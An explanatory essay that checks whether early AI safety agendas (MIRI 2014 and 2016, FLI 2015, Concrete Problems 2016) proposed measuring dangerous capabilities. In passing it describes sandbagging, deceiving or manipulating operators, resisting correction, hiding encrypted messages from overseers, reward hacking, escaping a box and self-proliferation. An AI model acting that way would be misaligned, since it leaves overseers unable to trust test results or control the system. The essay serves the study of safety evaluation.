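# Why the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016 did not propose measuring dangerous capabilities

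## What capability evaluation is and which agendas left it out

Capability evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers now run such tests on new models, and some of the tests look for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as breaking into protected computers or building a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that requires stronger security and tighter release controls once a model reaches a given level of ability, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Regulators have used a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

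Technical research on AI safety took shape in a handful of research agendas from 2014 to 2016. Several of the researchers behind them expected machines to eventually outthink people in almost every field, but none of the agendas proposed measuring how close the AI systems of the time were to being dangerous.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses "model evaluation" for any empirical assessment of a model's properties, from gender bias to the habit of reciting copyrighted text. A capability evaluation is a narrower kind that tests what a system can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm. The paper focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It lists nine kinds of ability that could contribute to such harm, including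 cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation". The last of these covers a model that escapes its surroundings, earns money and spends it on computers to run other AI systems. The list leaves out skills that are useful for nearly everything, such as understanding text, although an attacker would need those too.

An impressive ability is not necessarily dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, defines danger in relation to a particular actor and a particular harm. It counts an ability as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to that harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well and still bring a lone user no closer to a bomb, because it supplies neither centrifuges nor fissile material. The same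 explanation could be much more useful to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government sets in advance and at which it intends to act. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives three requirements for a good threshold. There should be reason to think that a model at that level makes the harm more likely. Experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. The people running the test should set the threshold while they design the test, before they see any scores. The timing matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

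A model's score also depends on the prompts, tools and time it is given, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Four kinds of measurement

Researchers had been measuring AI systems for decades before anyone tested whether one was dangerous. "Measurement" covers several activities that are easy to confuse.

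The most common kind of evaluation scores progress on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare methods. When DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games, its researchers ran it on many games and recorded the points, which show how good the learning method is at Atari.

Forecasting differs from capability evaluation. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call for research on when, and in what order, machines will take over various jobs. A forecaster can estimate these dates without testing a running system.

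Other tests check whether a system behaves safely. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggest a toy world in which an agent has to move a block across a space full of vases. Researchers would reward the agent only for moving the block, rearrange the obstacles at every attempt so that it cannot memorise a route, and watch whether it learns to go around the vases without being told to.

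To test for a dangerous ability such as cyber-offence, an evaluator gives a model a piece of software with a flaw in it and checks whether the model can find the flaw and write code that exploits it.

In both the vase experiment and the hacking test, a researcher puts a system into an artificial setting and watches what happens. If the agent smashes the vases, the researcher learns only that its training method is poor, not that the agent is powerful. A model that exploits the flaw has done what the tester told it to do, but the result is still bad news because a criminal could give the same instruction.

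For this reason Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm. Their rule of thumb, which combines the two, is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Only very strong evidence of good behaviour and very strong controls on misuse would then justify releasing it.

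### A four-part test

What would an agenda from 2015 have had to contain to count as a proposal to measure danger? A passing mention of testing is too little to ask for, and a modern safety policy is too much. A reasonable standard has four parts. The proposal

1. names a dangerous ability;
2. tests real systems for it;
3. sets a level, or tracks the distance to one;
4. ties the result to a decision.

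Tracking the distance to a threshold is enough, even if nobody has set the threshold, because thresholds are hard to set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that listed abilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Anthropic committed to keep assessing those risks and to set the thresholds in a later version. It would be odd to hold authors in 2014 to a stricter standard than a leading developer met a decade later.

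Suppose a laboratory had announced in 2015 that, twice a year, it would give its best program-analysis system fifty pieces of software with known security holes and count how many the system could break into without human help. If the count went above ten, the laboratory would stop releasing the system's code and bring in outside reviewers. This proposal would count as capability evaluation because it specifies an ability (breaking into software), tests real systems, sets a level (ten out of fifty), and ties the result to a decision about release.

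Researchers at the time could have imagined all of this. Russell and colleagues thought it probable that attackers would use machine learning, and they pointed to existing work on detecting exploitable errors in programs. Amodei and colleagues describe in a footnote a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. These examples bear on whether the standard is fair, since its vocabulary comes from later practice. An agenda could meet it without foreseeing large language models.

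Suppose the laboratory had instead offered to publish a yearly chart of the best scores in image recognition, speech recognition and Go, so that the public could see how fast AI was moving. The chart would have been useful, and it would have drawn on real tests of real systems. But it would not have counted as a dangerous capability evaluation, because none of the three skills is dangerous in itself and nobody would have promised to act when a score reached a given level.

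### The early agendas

Four documents make up the early agendas. The first is *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It sets out theoretical problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers should solve before anyone builds a machine smarter than people. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives the release date as 23 December 2014. The same report also exists under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Both versions carry the report number 2014–8 and cover the same six topics.

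The article by Russell and colleagues sets out the research priorities of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. It grew out of a conference in 2015 and appeared in *AI Magazine* that year; the 2016 date is that of a copy its authors posted online the following February. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016, with most of its authors at large machine-learning laboratories. A month later MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which surveys eight topics and is closer to the machine learning of the day than MIRI's first. MIRI's announcement of 27 July, *New paper* (2016), explains how these topics relate to the older agenda and to *Concrete Problems*. The second agenda also directs readers to the other three documents, so there was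 already some basis in 2016 for treating the four as a group.

| Date | Authors | Institution | Problems named |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | MIRI | Realistic world models (learning about a world that contains the learner); decision theory; logical uncertainty (reasoning without time to work out every consequence); Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than the reasoner); error-tolerant designs (agents that accept correction); value learning |
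| 2015 | Russell and colleagues | FLI priorities; authors at UC Berkeley, Oxford and MIT | Economic effects; law and ethics; verification (proof that a system meets its specification); validity (whether the specification was the right one); security; control |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, UC Berkeley | Negative side effects; reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designer did not intend); scalable oversight (supervision when human checking is expensive); safe exploration; robustness to distributional shift (conditions unlike those in training) |
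| July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | MIRI | Inductive ambiguity identification (noticing what the training data leave open); robust human imitation; informed oversight; generalizable environmental goals (goals about the world instead of the sensors); conservative concepts; impact measures; mild optimization (not trying too hard); averting instrumental incentives (such as the incentive to deceive operators) |

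Apart from FLI's questions on economics, law and ethics, nearly everything in the right-hand column concerns how to build a system that does what its makers want and stays under their control. No entry in the table covers the separate question of how much the system could do if someone gave it a harmful task.

None of the four documents contains a proposal that passes the four-part test, though some of the wording could be mistaken for one. Soares and Fallenstein want a "metric" for how well an agent would perform in the real world, by which they mean a mathematical definition on which to build a theory. They cite as a first attempt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal measure of intelligence", which scores an idealised agent on how well it learns its environment and collects reward. Nobody could have used such a formula to find out whether a program running in 2014 was a threat. Russell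 and colleagues call in passing for secure "test-beds for AI systems at a variety of capability levels". This is close to modern practice, but they name no dangerous ability, no level at which to worry and nobody who would act on the results.

In a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2014 document, one reader doubted that anyone could work out a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. The reader argued that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that an agenda with no place for monitoring capability development, or for taking part in it, might need revision. Monitoring in this loose sense would not count as capability evaluation either. But the comment shows that at least one reader of the agendas thought safety researchers should track what machines can do, and raised the idea with MIRI.

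### The systems their authors could see

The AI systems of 2014–2016 were very unlike today's. When MIRI released its first agenda, DeepMind's Atari player was among the most striking learning systems in existence. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The program received the screen image, tried moves and adjusted itself toward whatever raised the score. DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo, its Go program, until early 2016, after the first two agendas had come out. AlphaGo combined a search through simulated continuations of the game with neural networks trained partly on examples and partly by reinforcement learning, and it beat a human champion.

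Taylor and colleagues open their survey with these two systems, then add a program that captioned pictures and another that learned a visual concept from a single example. About a year earlier, Russell and colleagues cited successes in "component tasks" such as speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and legged locomotion.

Each of these programs did the task it was trained for and very little else. DeepMind used one learning method for all the Atari games but trained a fresh network on each, so a network that had mastered one game was of no use for the next. AlphaGo took in Go positions and put out Go moves, so nobody could even ask it about a virus or a password. A developer who knew the training task therefore knew more or less everything the program could do, and a tester could quickly have ruled out the nine dangerous abilities that Shevlane and colleagues list.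 General-purpose models have changed this, because the most advanced ones often show abilities their developers did not foresee, as Shevlane and colleagues observe. Evaluators now have a reason to test for latent abilities, meaning things a model can do that nobody specifically trained or tested it for.

The older systems did behave in unexpected ways within narrow settings. Amodei and colleagues mention learning agents that found bugs in video games and used them to win. From more capable systems, they mostly feared physical or operational harm, such as a robot damaging an office or a program overloading a power grid. They reasoned that a system which only gives recommendations to people, such as speech software, typically has limited potential for harm, and that the risk grows when machines control things directly. By that reasoning, a chatbot that coaches someone through making a pathogen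 would have ranked among the safer systems, because it only gives advice.

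## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agendas of 2014 and 2016

MIRI's agenda of 2014 starts from three questions about a machine smarter than people: how its designers can get it to reliably pursue the goals they give it, how they can write down goals worth pursuing, and how they can get it to help them fix the mistakes its first version is bound to contain. Soares and Fallenstein thought such a machine would by default have reason to deceive its operators and resist repair, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Their six research topics address these questions. They also explained how they chose the topics, so readers can check whether work on measuring dangerous capabilities would have qualified.

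### The criteria for choosing problems

In the retitled version of the report, Soares and Fallenstein write that a research topic should be tractable, uncrowded, focused, and impossible to hand over to forerunners of the eventual AI system.

A problem is tractable if it is concrete and allows immediate progress. The institute's researchers thought most of the work of aligning a superhuman machine failed this criterion because nobody had a working design for one. Measurement faced a milder form of the same difficulty. Nobody could test a superhuman machine in 2014, but a researcher could have written a set of hacking problems and run the program-analysis software of the day on them. Tests for most other dangerous abilities would probably have produced only scores of zero, but those would have provided a baseline for later scores. On balance, measuring dangerous capabilities meets the criterion.

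Measuring dangerous capabilities also met the criterion that a problem not already be crowded. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they called "absolutely crucial", because an active community was already studying it. By that reasoning they would also have left out ordinary benchmarks. But the people building benchmarks were testing image recognition and speech, and had no particular reason to start testing for capabilities involving weapons or deception.

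Measuring dangerous capabilities fails the criterion of focus, which required a topic to yield tools for designing aligned systems in particular, as opposed to intelligent systems in general. A test can show that a program is able to break into a server, but not how to build one that won't, and a good measure of ability is also useful to people who want to increase ability. Still, Soares and Fallenstein wanted focus because they feared that AI would become powerful before the theory needed to align it was ready, and that teams in this position would cut corners. Somebody has to track what AI can do to notice that this is happening. They also applied the criterion fairly leniently to their own topics, granting that decision theory and logical uncertainty strike some readers as generic AI research and that progress on them might make intelligent systems easier to build.

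The last criterion is whether the work can be delegated to machines. Soares and Fallenstein expected early smart machines to do much of the remaining research. They were content to leave computer vision to these machines, since almost any agent would want to see better. They were not willing to delegate corrigibility, the design of agents that accept correction, because a machine with a motive to deceive cannot be trusted with that work. Such a machine also cannot be trusted to write the tests meant to reveal its own abilities, and people need the results of those tests before they have the machine.

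So measurement meets three of the criteria and fails one on a strict reading. I doubt this one failure is enough to explain why measurement is absent from the agenda, which contains a better explanation.

Soares and Fallenstein chose research that would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. Because their plan did not depend on timing, measuring how close such systems were would have had little value to them. In the same section of their report, they warn that developers may urgently need a finished theory of corrigibility some decades from now and find that the field has hardly advanced, but they propose no way to tell when that time is near.

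### The argument that testing is not enough

The 2014 agenda does discuss testing, and its argument against relying on it runs as follows.

1. Search processes use whatever is within reach. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell once set a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.
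2. The algorithm would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Good behaviour in a test setting is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in the real world.
3. The gap widens with intelligence, because a superintelligent machine might find strategies that its programmers have neither seen nor imagined.
4. A mistake with such a machine could be catastrophic.
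5. Testing plus a gut feeling that the system will go on working is therefore insufficient, even if the testing is extensive. The designers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well.

Soares and Fallenstein use "formal understanding" to mean knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and precisely why this practical system can be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until there is a practical system to study, but work on the first could begin immediately and makes up most of the agenda.

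Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations and backtracks from the bad ones. No computer can build the whole tree, but Shannon's description let programmers say what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an ideal for general intelligence. Without one, they argued, anyone who evaluates a real system has to rely on unreliable intuition.

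This holds up well as an argument about safety, because the claim that a system will behave well covers every situation it will ever meet, and a tester can only sample a few. But a single success is enough to establish that a system can do something dangerous. In the oscillator example, the algorithm built a radio, which established that it could do so without anyone needing a theory of evolved circuits.

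Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), later made the same distinction in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They write that a completed task conclusively establishes an ability, so evaluations can give a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. Their best example is a set of tests in which a model had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

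A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will do about as well on further questions from that set, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out real attacks, which do not come from a standard set. A misaligned system might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which Barnett and Thiergart call sandbagging. Soares and Fallenstein had warned of something similar, that punishing an agent for trying to seize control would only teach it to mollify its programmers until it had a decisive advantage. These are reasons to distrust a reassuring result, but almost none of them undermines an alarming one, since a system cannot easily fake a working exploit.

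The 2014 argument therefore rules out using tests to certify that a system is safe, but not using them to warn that it is dangerous. Rejecting that second use requires a further premise, such as that the warning would come too late to be useful. Someone who expected a fast takeoff, with AI going from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, might well have accepted that premise.

### The eight topics of 2016

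Taylor and colleagues wrote their agenda around machine learning, so one might expect it to be closer to working systems and have more room for measuring them. The workshop slides *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) list among the agenda's assumptions that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon. If that assumption was right, knowing when it would arrive had become more important.

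The agenda has a rule, however, that works against measurement. A solution must apply to systems much more capable than those that existed at the time, and it is unsatisfactory if it depends on the system not knowing some fact or being unable to come up with some strategy. The rule is sensible for designers, who want methods that keep working as machines improve. But it also leads researchers to assume that the machine can do nearly anything, so they have no need to find out what it can do now.

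The first three topics concern what MIRI calls act-based agents, which act on their users' short-term preferences and so have less autonomy. In *inductive ambiguity identification*, a learner has to detect when its training data fit more than one explanation. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better learner would consider both explanations and ask a human when shown an American tank in sunshine. *Robust human imitation* aims to find a score that increases as a system gets better at imitating a trusted person. One suggestion is to train a second system to tell the machine's answers from the person's, and to reward the first when the second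 mistakes its answers for the person's.

*Informed oversight* is the problem of how a human can judge work whose flaws are hard to see. A system that writes novels may be much less intelligent than its reader and still get away with plagiarism, because copying is easier than detecting it. In a more extreme case, a system draws cats and hides encrypted messages in the finest details of the pixels. No overseer, however intelligent, can tell these pictures from innocent ones without the key.

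The remedy that Taylor and colleagues discuss, which comes from Paul Christiano, is to have the system produce an action *a* and a report *r*. For the novelist, *a* is the story and *r* might be a list of the books it borrows from. Training would then reward two quantities:

- how favourably the overseer rates *a* after reading *r*;
- how informative *r* is about *a*, even when the information lowers the rating of *a*.

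Together, the two quantities describe how well a particular overseer can judge a particular piece of work, and neither measures a dangerous ability. A system that designed a lethal virus could do very well on the second quantity if it documented every step, while a mediocre plagiarist that hid its sources would do badly. Deception is a related dangerous ability, and someone could have measured it by counting how often a human judge failed to notice that a system's novel was copied. Taylor and colleagues wanted to train the system to be candid, but they did not propose measuring how well it could deceive if it tried.

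The next two topics deal with goals. In *generalizable environmental goals*, the task is to put a sandwich in a room, and the worry is a system that puts a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing each state of the world *S* by a short list of features φ(*S*), and scoring it by its distance from a state *G* that certainly contains a sandwich:

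U(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²

The difficulty is finding features that distinguish the sandwich from the photograph. The score measures success at the task, so a dangerous system and a harmless one would get the same score for the same sandwich. *Conservative concepts* is about edge cases. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers should make an average one, even though a tiny one would be cheaper and might still count as a screwdriver.

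### What an impact measure measures

*Impact measures* sound more like a gauge of danger than anything else on the list. The aim is a penalty that stops a system from causing large side effects, such as tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials when someone asks it to build a house. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that works in four steps. Choose a variable *V* that sums up the state of the world in a few important features. Define a null policy ∅, which serves as the baseline. Predict how *V* will turn out if the system follows its plan π, and how it will turn out under ∅. The impact of the plan is the gap between the two predictions:

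impact(π) = D( P(*V* | π), P(*V* | ∅) )

Each P is a probability distribution, since the future is uncertain, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. One candidate for D is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability.

Suppose a street has ten houses, *V* is the number of houses standing, and the null policy is to do nothing. If the machine does nothing, ten houses will stand. If it buys timber and builds a house, there will be eleven, and the impact is one. If it strips two of the neighbours' houses to build the new one, there will be nine, and the impact is also one. A richer *V* would distinguish these plans, but it would not solve what Taylor and colleagues consider the main problem. When the owner moves into the new house, the owner's life and the local economy change for years, and all of that counts as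 impact. The machine could lower its score by building the house and keeping the owner out. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a theory of cause and effect might help by exempting the consequences of achieving the goal itself.

The impact score applies to a plan, so the same machine will get a low score for tidying a desk and a high one for flooding the building. A dangerous-capability evaluation assesses the machine by looking for the worst outcome among all the plans it could find and carry out if somebody asked it to. An impact penalty that worked perfectly would keep the impact of the machine's plan low without changing the worst outcome it could cause if asked. The proposal also relies on the system's learned model of how its actions change the world, so a system with a poor model could cause a disaster with a low predicted impact.

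*Mild optimization*, the seventh topic, comes closer to measuring capabilities. Taylor and colleagues want systems that do not try harder than a task requires. If a system is asked to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first qualifying plan it finds may be to make as many as physically possible. One alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of available actions instead of taking the best one. They admit that it is "not yet clear how to measure optimization", but mention two existing formulas that come near it: Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, and "empowerment", which uses information theory to express how much control an agent has over its surroundings. They suggest penalising a system for scoring high on a metric of this kind. They also suggest that, with other safeguards in place, one might tune a system's capabilities until it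 could achieve only good-enough results, which would require measuring those capabilities.

They also propose a test. Researchers would build a series of Atari-style games with bugs that only a clever sequence of moves could exploit, then compare training methods to find those that earn a high score without exploiting the bugs. Finding and exploiting software bugs is a dangerous ability, or at least an early form of one. If the researchers had instead rewarded the learners for exploiting the bugs and counted how many the learners found each year, they would have had a primitive cyber evaluation.

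The last topic, *averting instrumental incentives*, is about systems that have no motive to deceive people, compete for resources or interfere with their own off switch. The research described is mostly mathematical work on combining goals so that a machine neither causes nor prevents a switch from one goal to another, and none of it involves measuring existing systems.

### The two agendas and the four-part test

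Both documents go some way toward meeting the first part of the test, which requires a named dangerous ability. Soares and Fallenstein write that a superintelligent system could acquire hardware, alter its own software and create subagents. Taylor and colleagues write about manipulating operators and competing for resources. Modern evaluators test for several of these things. But the agendas describe them as things a future machine could do or would want to do, and don't propose checking whether a present machine can do them.

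The 2014 agenda analyses idealised agents on paper. The only capability level it names is "smarter than human", and its only instruction to developers is to use caution. The 2016 agenda comes closer to measuring dangerous capabilities, because its games with planted bugs would have tested real learning programs. But the results would have shown researchers which training method to prefer. The agenda does not set a level of bug-finding that should cause concern, or tie such a level to a decision about a system.

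Taylor and colleagues predicted that smarter systems would find more loopholes in training procedures and test regimes. A laboratory could have checked this by running learners of increasing strength on the same games and plotting the number of loopholes they found against their strength. The curve would have helped track how far systems were from dangerous capabilities, but Taylor and colleagues did not propose measuring it.

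### What the institute has said since

MIRI's researchers now write about evaluations at length, mostly to warn against trusting them. Barnett and Thiergart grant that tests can help to assess misuse if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. They are more pessimistic about using tests to forecast dangerous abilities. Companies often assume in their policies that a milder "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one, leaving time to react. They argue that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that both abilities may appear together. They write that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken".

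That is a modest role, but it still amounts to an alarm, and they want developers to act on it. They recommend conservative red lines. A developer would commit to halting when a model trips a capability evaluation, and to resuming only with a principled case that continuing is safe. Outsiders should be able to verify the commitment. Because tests miss some abilities, the red lines should be set well below the level that would worry a developer with perfect tests. This recommendation has all the parts that the agendas lacked, except a definite list of abilities.

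Three other writers at the institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the thresholds in the early 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, gives their own views and not those of MIRI as a whole. They object that the policies treat a measured ability as if it were the real one. Where Google DeepMind writes of models "reaching" a critical level, they insert the words "assessed as", because the safeguards never switch on if a test misses an ability. They also object that no policy estimates how likely its tests are to have missed an ability, and that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances for a pause, although it kept the commitment to pause if its safeguards fall short.

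MIRI's governance team has since drafted a treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would work under inspection. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. Several existing models had already used more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose that limit to leave a margin for better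 algorithms, which by one estimate cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year.

The draft assigns capability evaluations to a technical body, which would test models trained within the limits to learn how much ability a given amount of computation produces and whether any model is becoming dangerous in a specific field. The body could order a pause in training if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and could use test results to revise the limits. The draft is vaguest about which abilities to look for, and leaves most of that to the technical body. The tests are mainly meant to reveal whether the ban's threshold is too high, and a good result would not entitle anyone to train above it.

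## The Future of Life Institute's research priorities and grants of 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered grants for work on its research priorities. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. That month FLI also issued an open letter based on the priorities document by Russell and colleagues, and more than 8,000 people signed the letter. FLI attached the priorities document to its first call for grant proposals, so a researcher who wanted to measure dangerous abilities would have looked in it for a topic to apply under.

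### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues divide the computer science of safe AI into four areas. *Verification* means proving that a system has certain properties. One of their examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose behaviour has a mathematical proof behind it that gives strong protection against crashes and unsafe operations. For an AI agent, such a proof would have the form

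if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

*Validity* covers what can go wrong even when the proof is correct. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the requirement ψ may be the wrong one. If designers ask a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. A robot with a stronger motor would do this faster, and would score very well on a test of how much dirt it could collect in an hour.

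*Security* is about keeping intruders from manipulating a system. Russell and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, as the type of weakness that better-verified programs could make rarer. *Control* is about whether people can still step in once a system is running. Their example is a self-driving car that has to hand the wheel back to a human driver, which raises the question of when and how it should do so.

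In all four areas, a system is judged by whether it does what its owner or designer intended. A criminal's hacking program could fully meet that standard. It could be proven to work, break into exactly the computers its owner intended, resist tampering by rival criminals, and stop when its owner told it to. Meeting the standard would not show how many computers the program could break into.

The long-term part of the document contains a partial exception, where Russell and colleagues suggest that a future theory might allow rigorous proofs that a system cannot take certain kinds of action or carry out certain kinds of reasoning. Such a proof would put an upper bound on what the system can do, which Barnett and Thiergart later argued that tests cannot provide. But the bound would come from how engineers had built the system and would not require any measurement.

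Russell and colleagues were unsure whether AI would make computer security easier or harder. They thought AI-based attacks might be extremely effective, but also that machine learning and more reliable software might make well-defended systems much safer than before. On cryptographic grounds, they leaned towards thinking that defenders would have the advantage, and they saw this as a reason to pursue defensive research. They did not propose an annual comparison of how many software flaws the best programs could find and how many they could repair, though this would have helped to settle the question.

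The research priorities also recommend an "experimental investigation of simple systems" that try to acquire resources or make their surroundings more convenient for themselves. This would study behaviour that could be dangerous in running systems. It would show whether a system tends to acquire resources, but not how much it could acquire if it tried.

### What the priorities document would measure

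Most of the document's proposals for measurement concern the economy. Besides forecasts of when jobs will become automated, Russell and colleagues want to know how automation will affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and information workers. They also ask which markets AI might disrupt, and suggest looking for complex ones with high rewards for navigating that complexity, such as finance and insurance. Finally, they want better measures of welfare, because GDP per person may miss many of automation's benefits and harms. For instance, if a free program replaced paid translators, GDP might fall even though more people could get translations.

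Labour-market forecasting has much in common with capability evaluation. To estimate when machines will replace bookkeepers, a careful forecaster would find out what bookkeeping software can already do and what it still gets wrong. A government could then respond by paying for retraining. The same method, applied to breaking into computer networks, would track how close AI is to acquiring a dangerous ability. But Russell and colleagues were thinking about unemployment and inequality in this part of the document, so they were interested in abilities that people are paid to use.

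Russell and colleagues also recommend theoretical and forecasting work on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself quickly and repeatedly. They quote a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, convened in 2008–09. Its members mostly doubted that an explosion would happen, but they still wanted better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to limit unexpected outcomes. Evaluators who search a new model for latent abilities do something similar. But the panel did not single out harmful behaviour, and Russell and colleagues do not turn its recommendation into a research topic of their own.

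### The companion survey

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is a longer document that FLI compiled for potential grantees. It repeats most of the priorities document and adds dozens of questions, some of them from MIRI's first agenda. Several of the added questions are much closer to capability evaluation than anything in the four early agendas.

The survey names dangerous abilities. Its compilers point out that computers had already overtaken people at arithmetic, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without creating any dramatic risk. They thought a dangerous system would probably need abilities of other kinds, and drew up a list from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

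- improving its own intelligence;
- planning, forecasting and setting priorities;
- understanding people well enough to manipulate or persuade them.

Persuasion, long-range planning and AI development are also on the list that Shevlane and colleagues published eight years later. The survey therefore passes the first part of the four-part test.

A passage on tripwires, alarms that shut a system down, covers two more parts. FLI's compilers imagine a powerful AI inside a "box", a sealed computing environment with very little access to the outside world, and ask how its keepers could detect an escape attempt. An alarm might go off when the AI uses memory or communication channels in an unexpected way, when it changes its own software beyond set limits, or in response to "some sort of high-level ability metric". The compilers ask what automatic response would then shut the machine down safely.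 They also ask what emergency plan an organisation or a country should have if general AI appears imminent, and when such a plan is worth drawing up.

The tripwire has a level set in advance and a decision that follows when the system reaches it, but it lacks a usable test. The compilers hoped that somebody would develop the metric by extending existing theoretical work on measuring general intelligence, including Legg's, but the formula that he and Hutter had proposed could not be applied to real programs. The alarm would also have come very late, because it was meant for a machine that the people running it already thought might escape. No program of 2015 needed a box of this kind, so nobody would have measured programs in the years when their scores were rising towards the danger level.

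The survey's section on psychological containment includes an experiment that researchers could have run immediately. In the "AI box experiment", one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another person to let it out. The survey proposed repeating the game, recording which strategies worked, and using the results to train AI researchers to resist manipulation. This tests a dangerous ability, but in a human. With a chatbot playing the AI, it would have been an early persuasion evaluation. A chatbot of 2015 would surely have lost every round, and later researchers would have had a baseline of zero.

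Elsewhere the compilers ask for a "red team", a group of friendly attackers, to look for holes in the box's software. This would test the box, not the AI's skill at getting out.

In the chapter on forecasting, the compilers ask how much notice people will have before general AI arrives, what developments could serve as "advance signposts", and which AI abilities would be necessary or sufficient for reaching it. In the chapter on policy, they ask how one might track the development of general AI. These questions meet half of the third part of the test because they concern the distance to a level, but that level is general intelligence as a whole, not any particular dangerous ability.

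Most of the forecasting methods they suggest pool judgement or extend trends, such as expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They would also have liked a forecasting tournament with five- and ten-year horizons. The nearest they come to measuring programs is citing a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that in six areas better algorithms had contributed almost as much to progress as better hardware. They call for more analysis of what such gains mean for the economy and productivity.

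The claim that the early agendas left out measurement holds for the four documents, but some of the people around them had clearly thought of tying a measured ability to a decision to stop. The survey contains a list of dangerous abilities, an alarm triggered by ability, a question about what to do when it sounds and a question about early signs. These are scattered over separate chapters, all but the list are questions left for others to answer, and nobody combined them into a test for the systems of the day.

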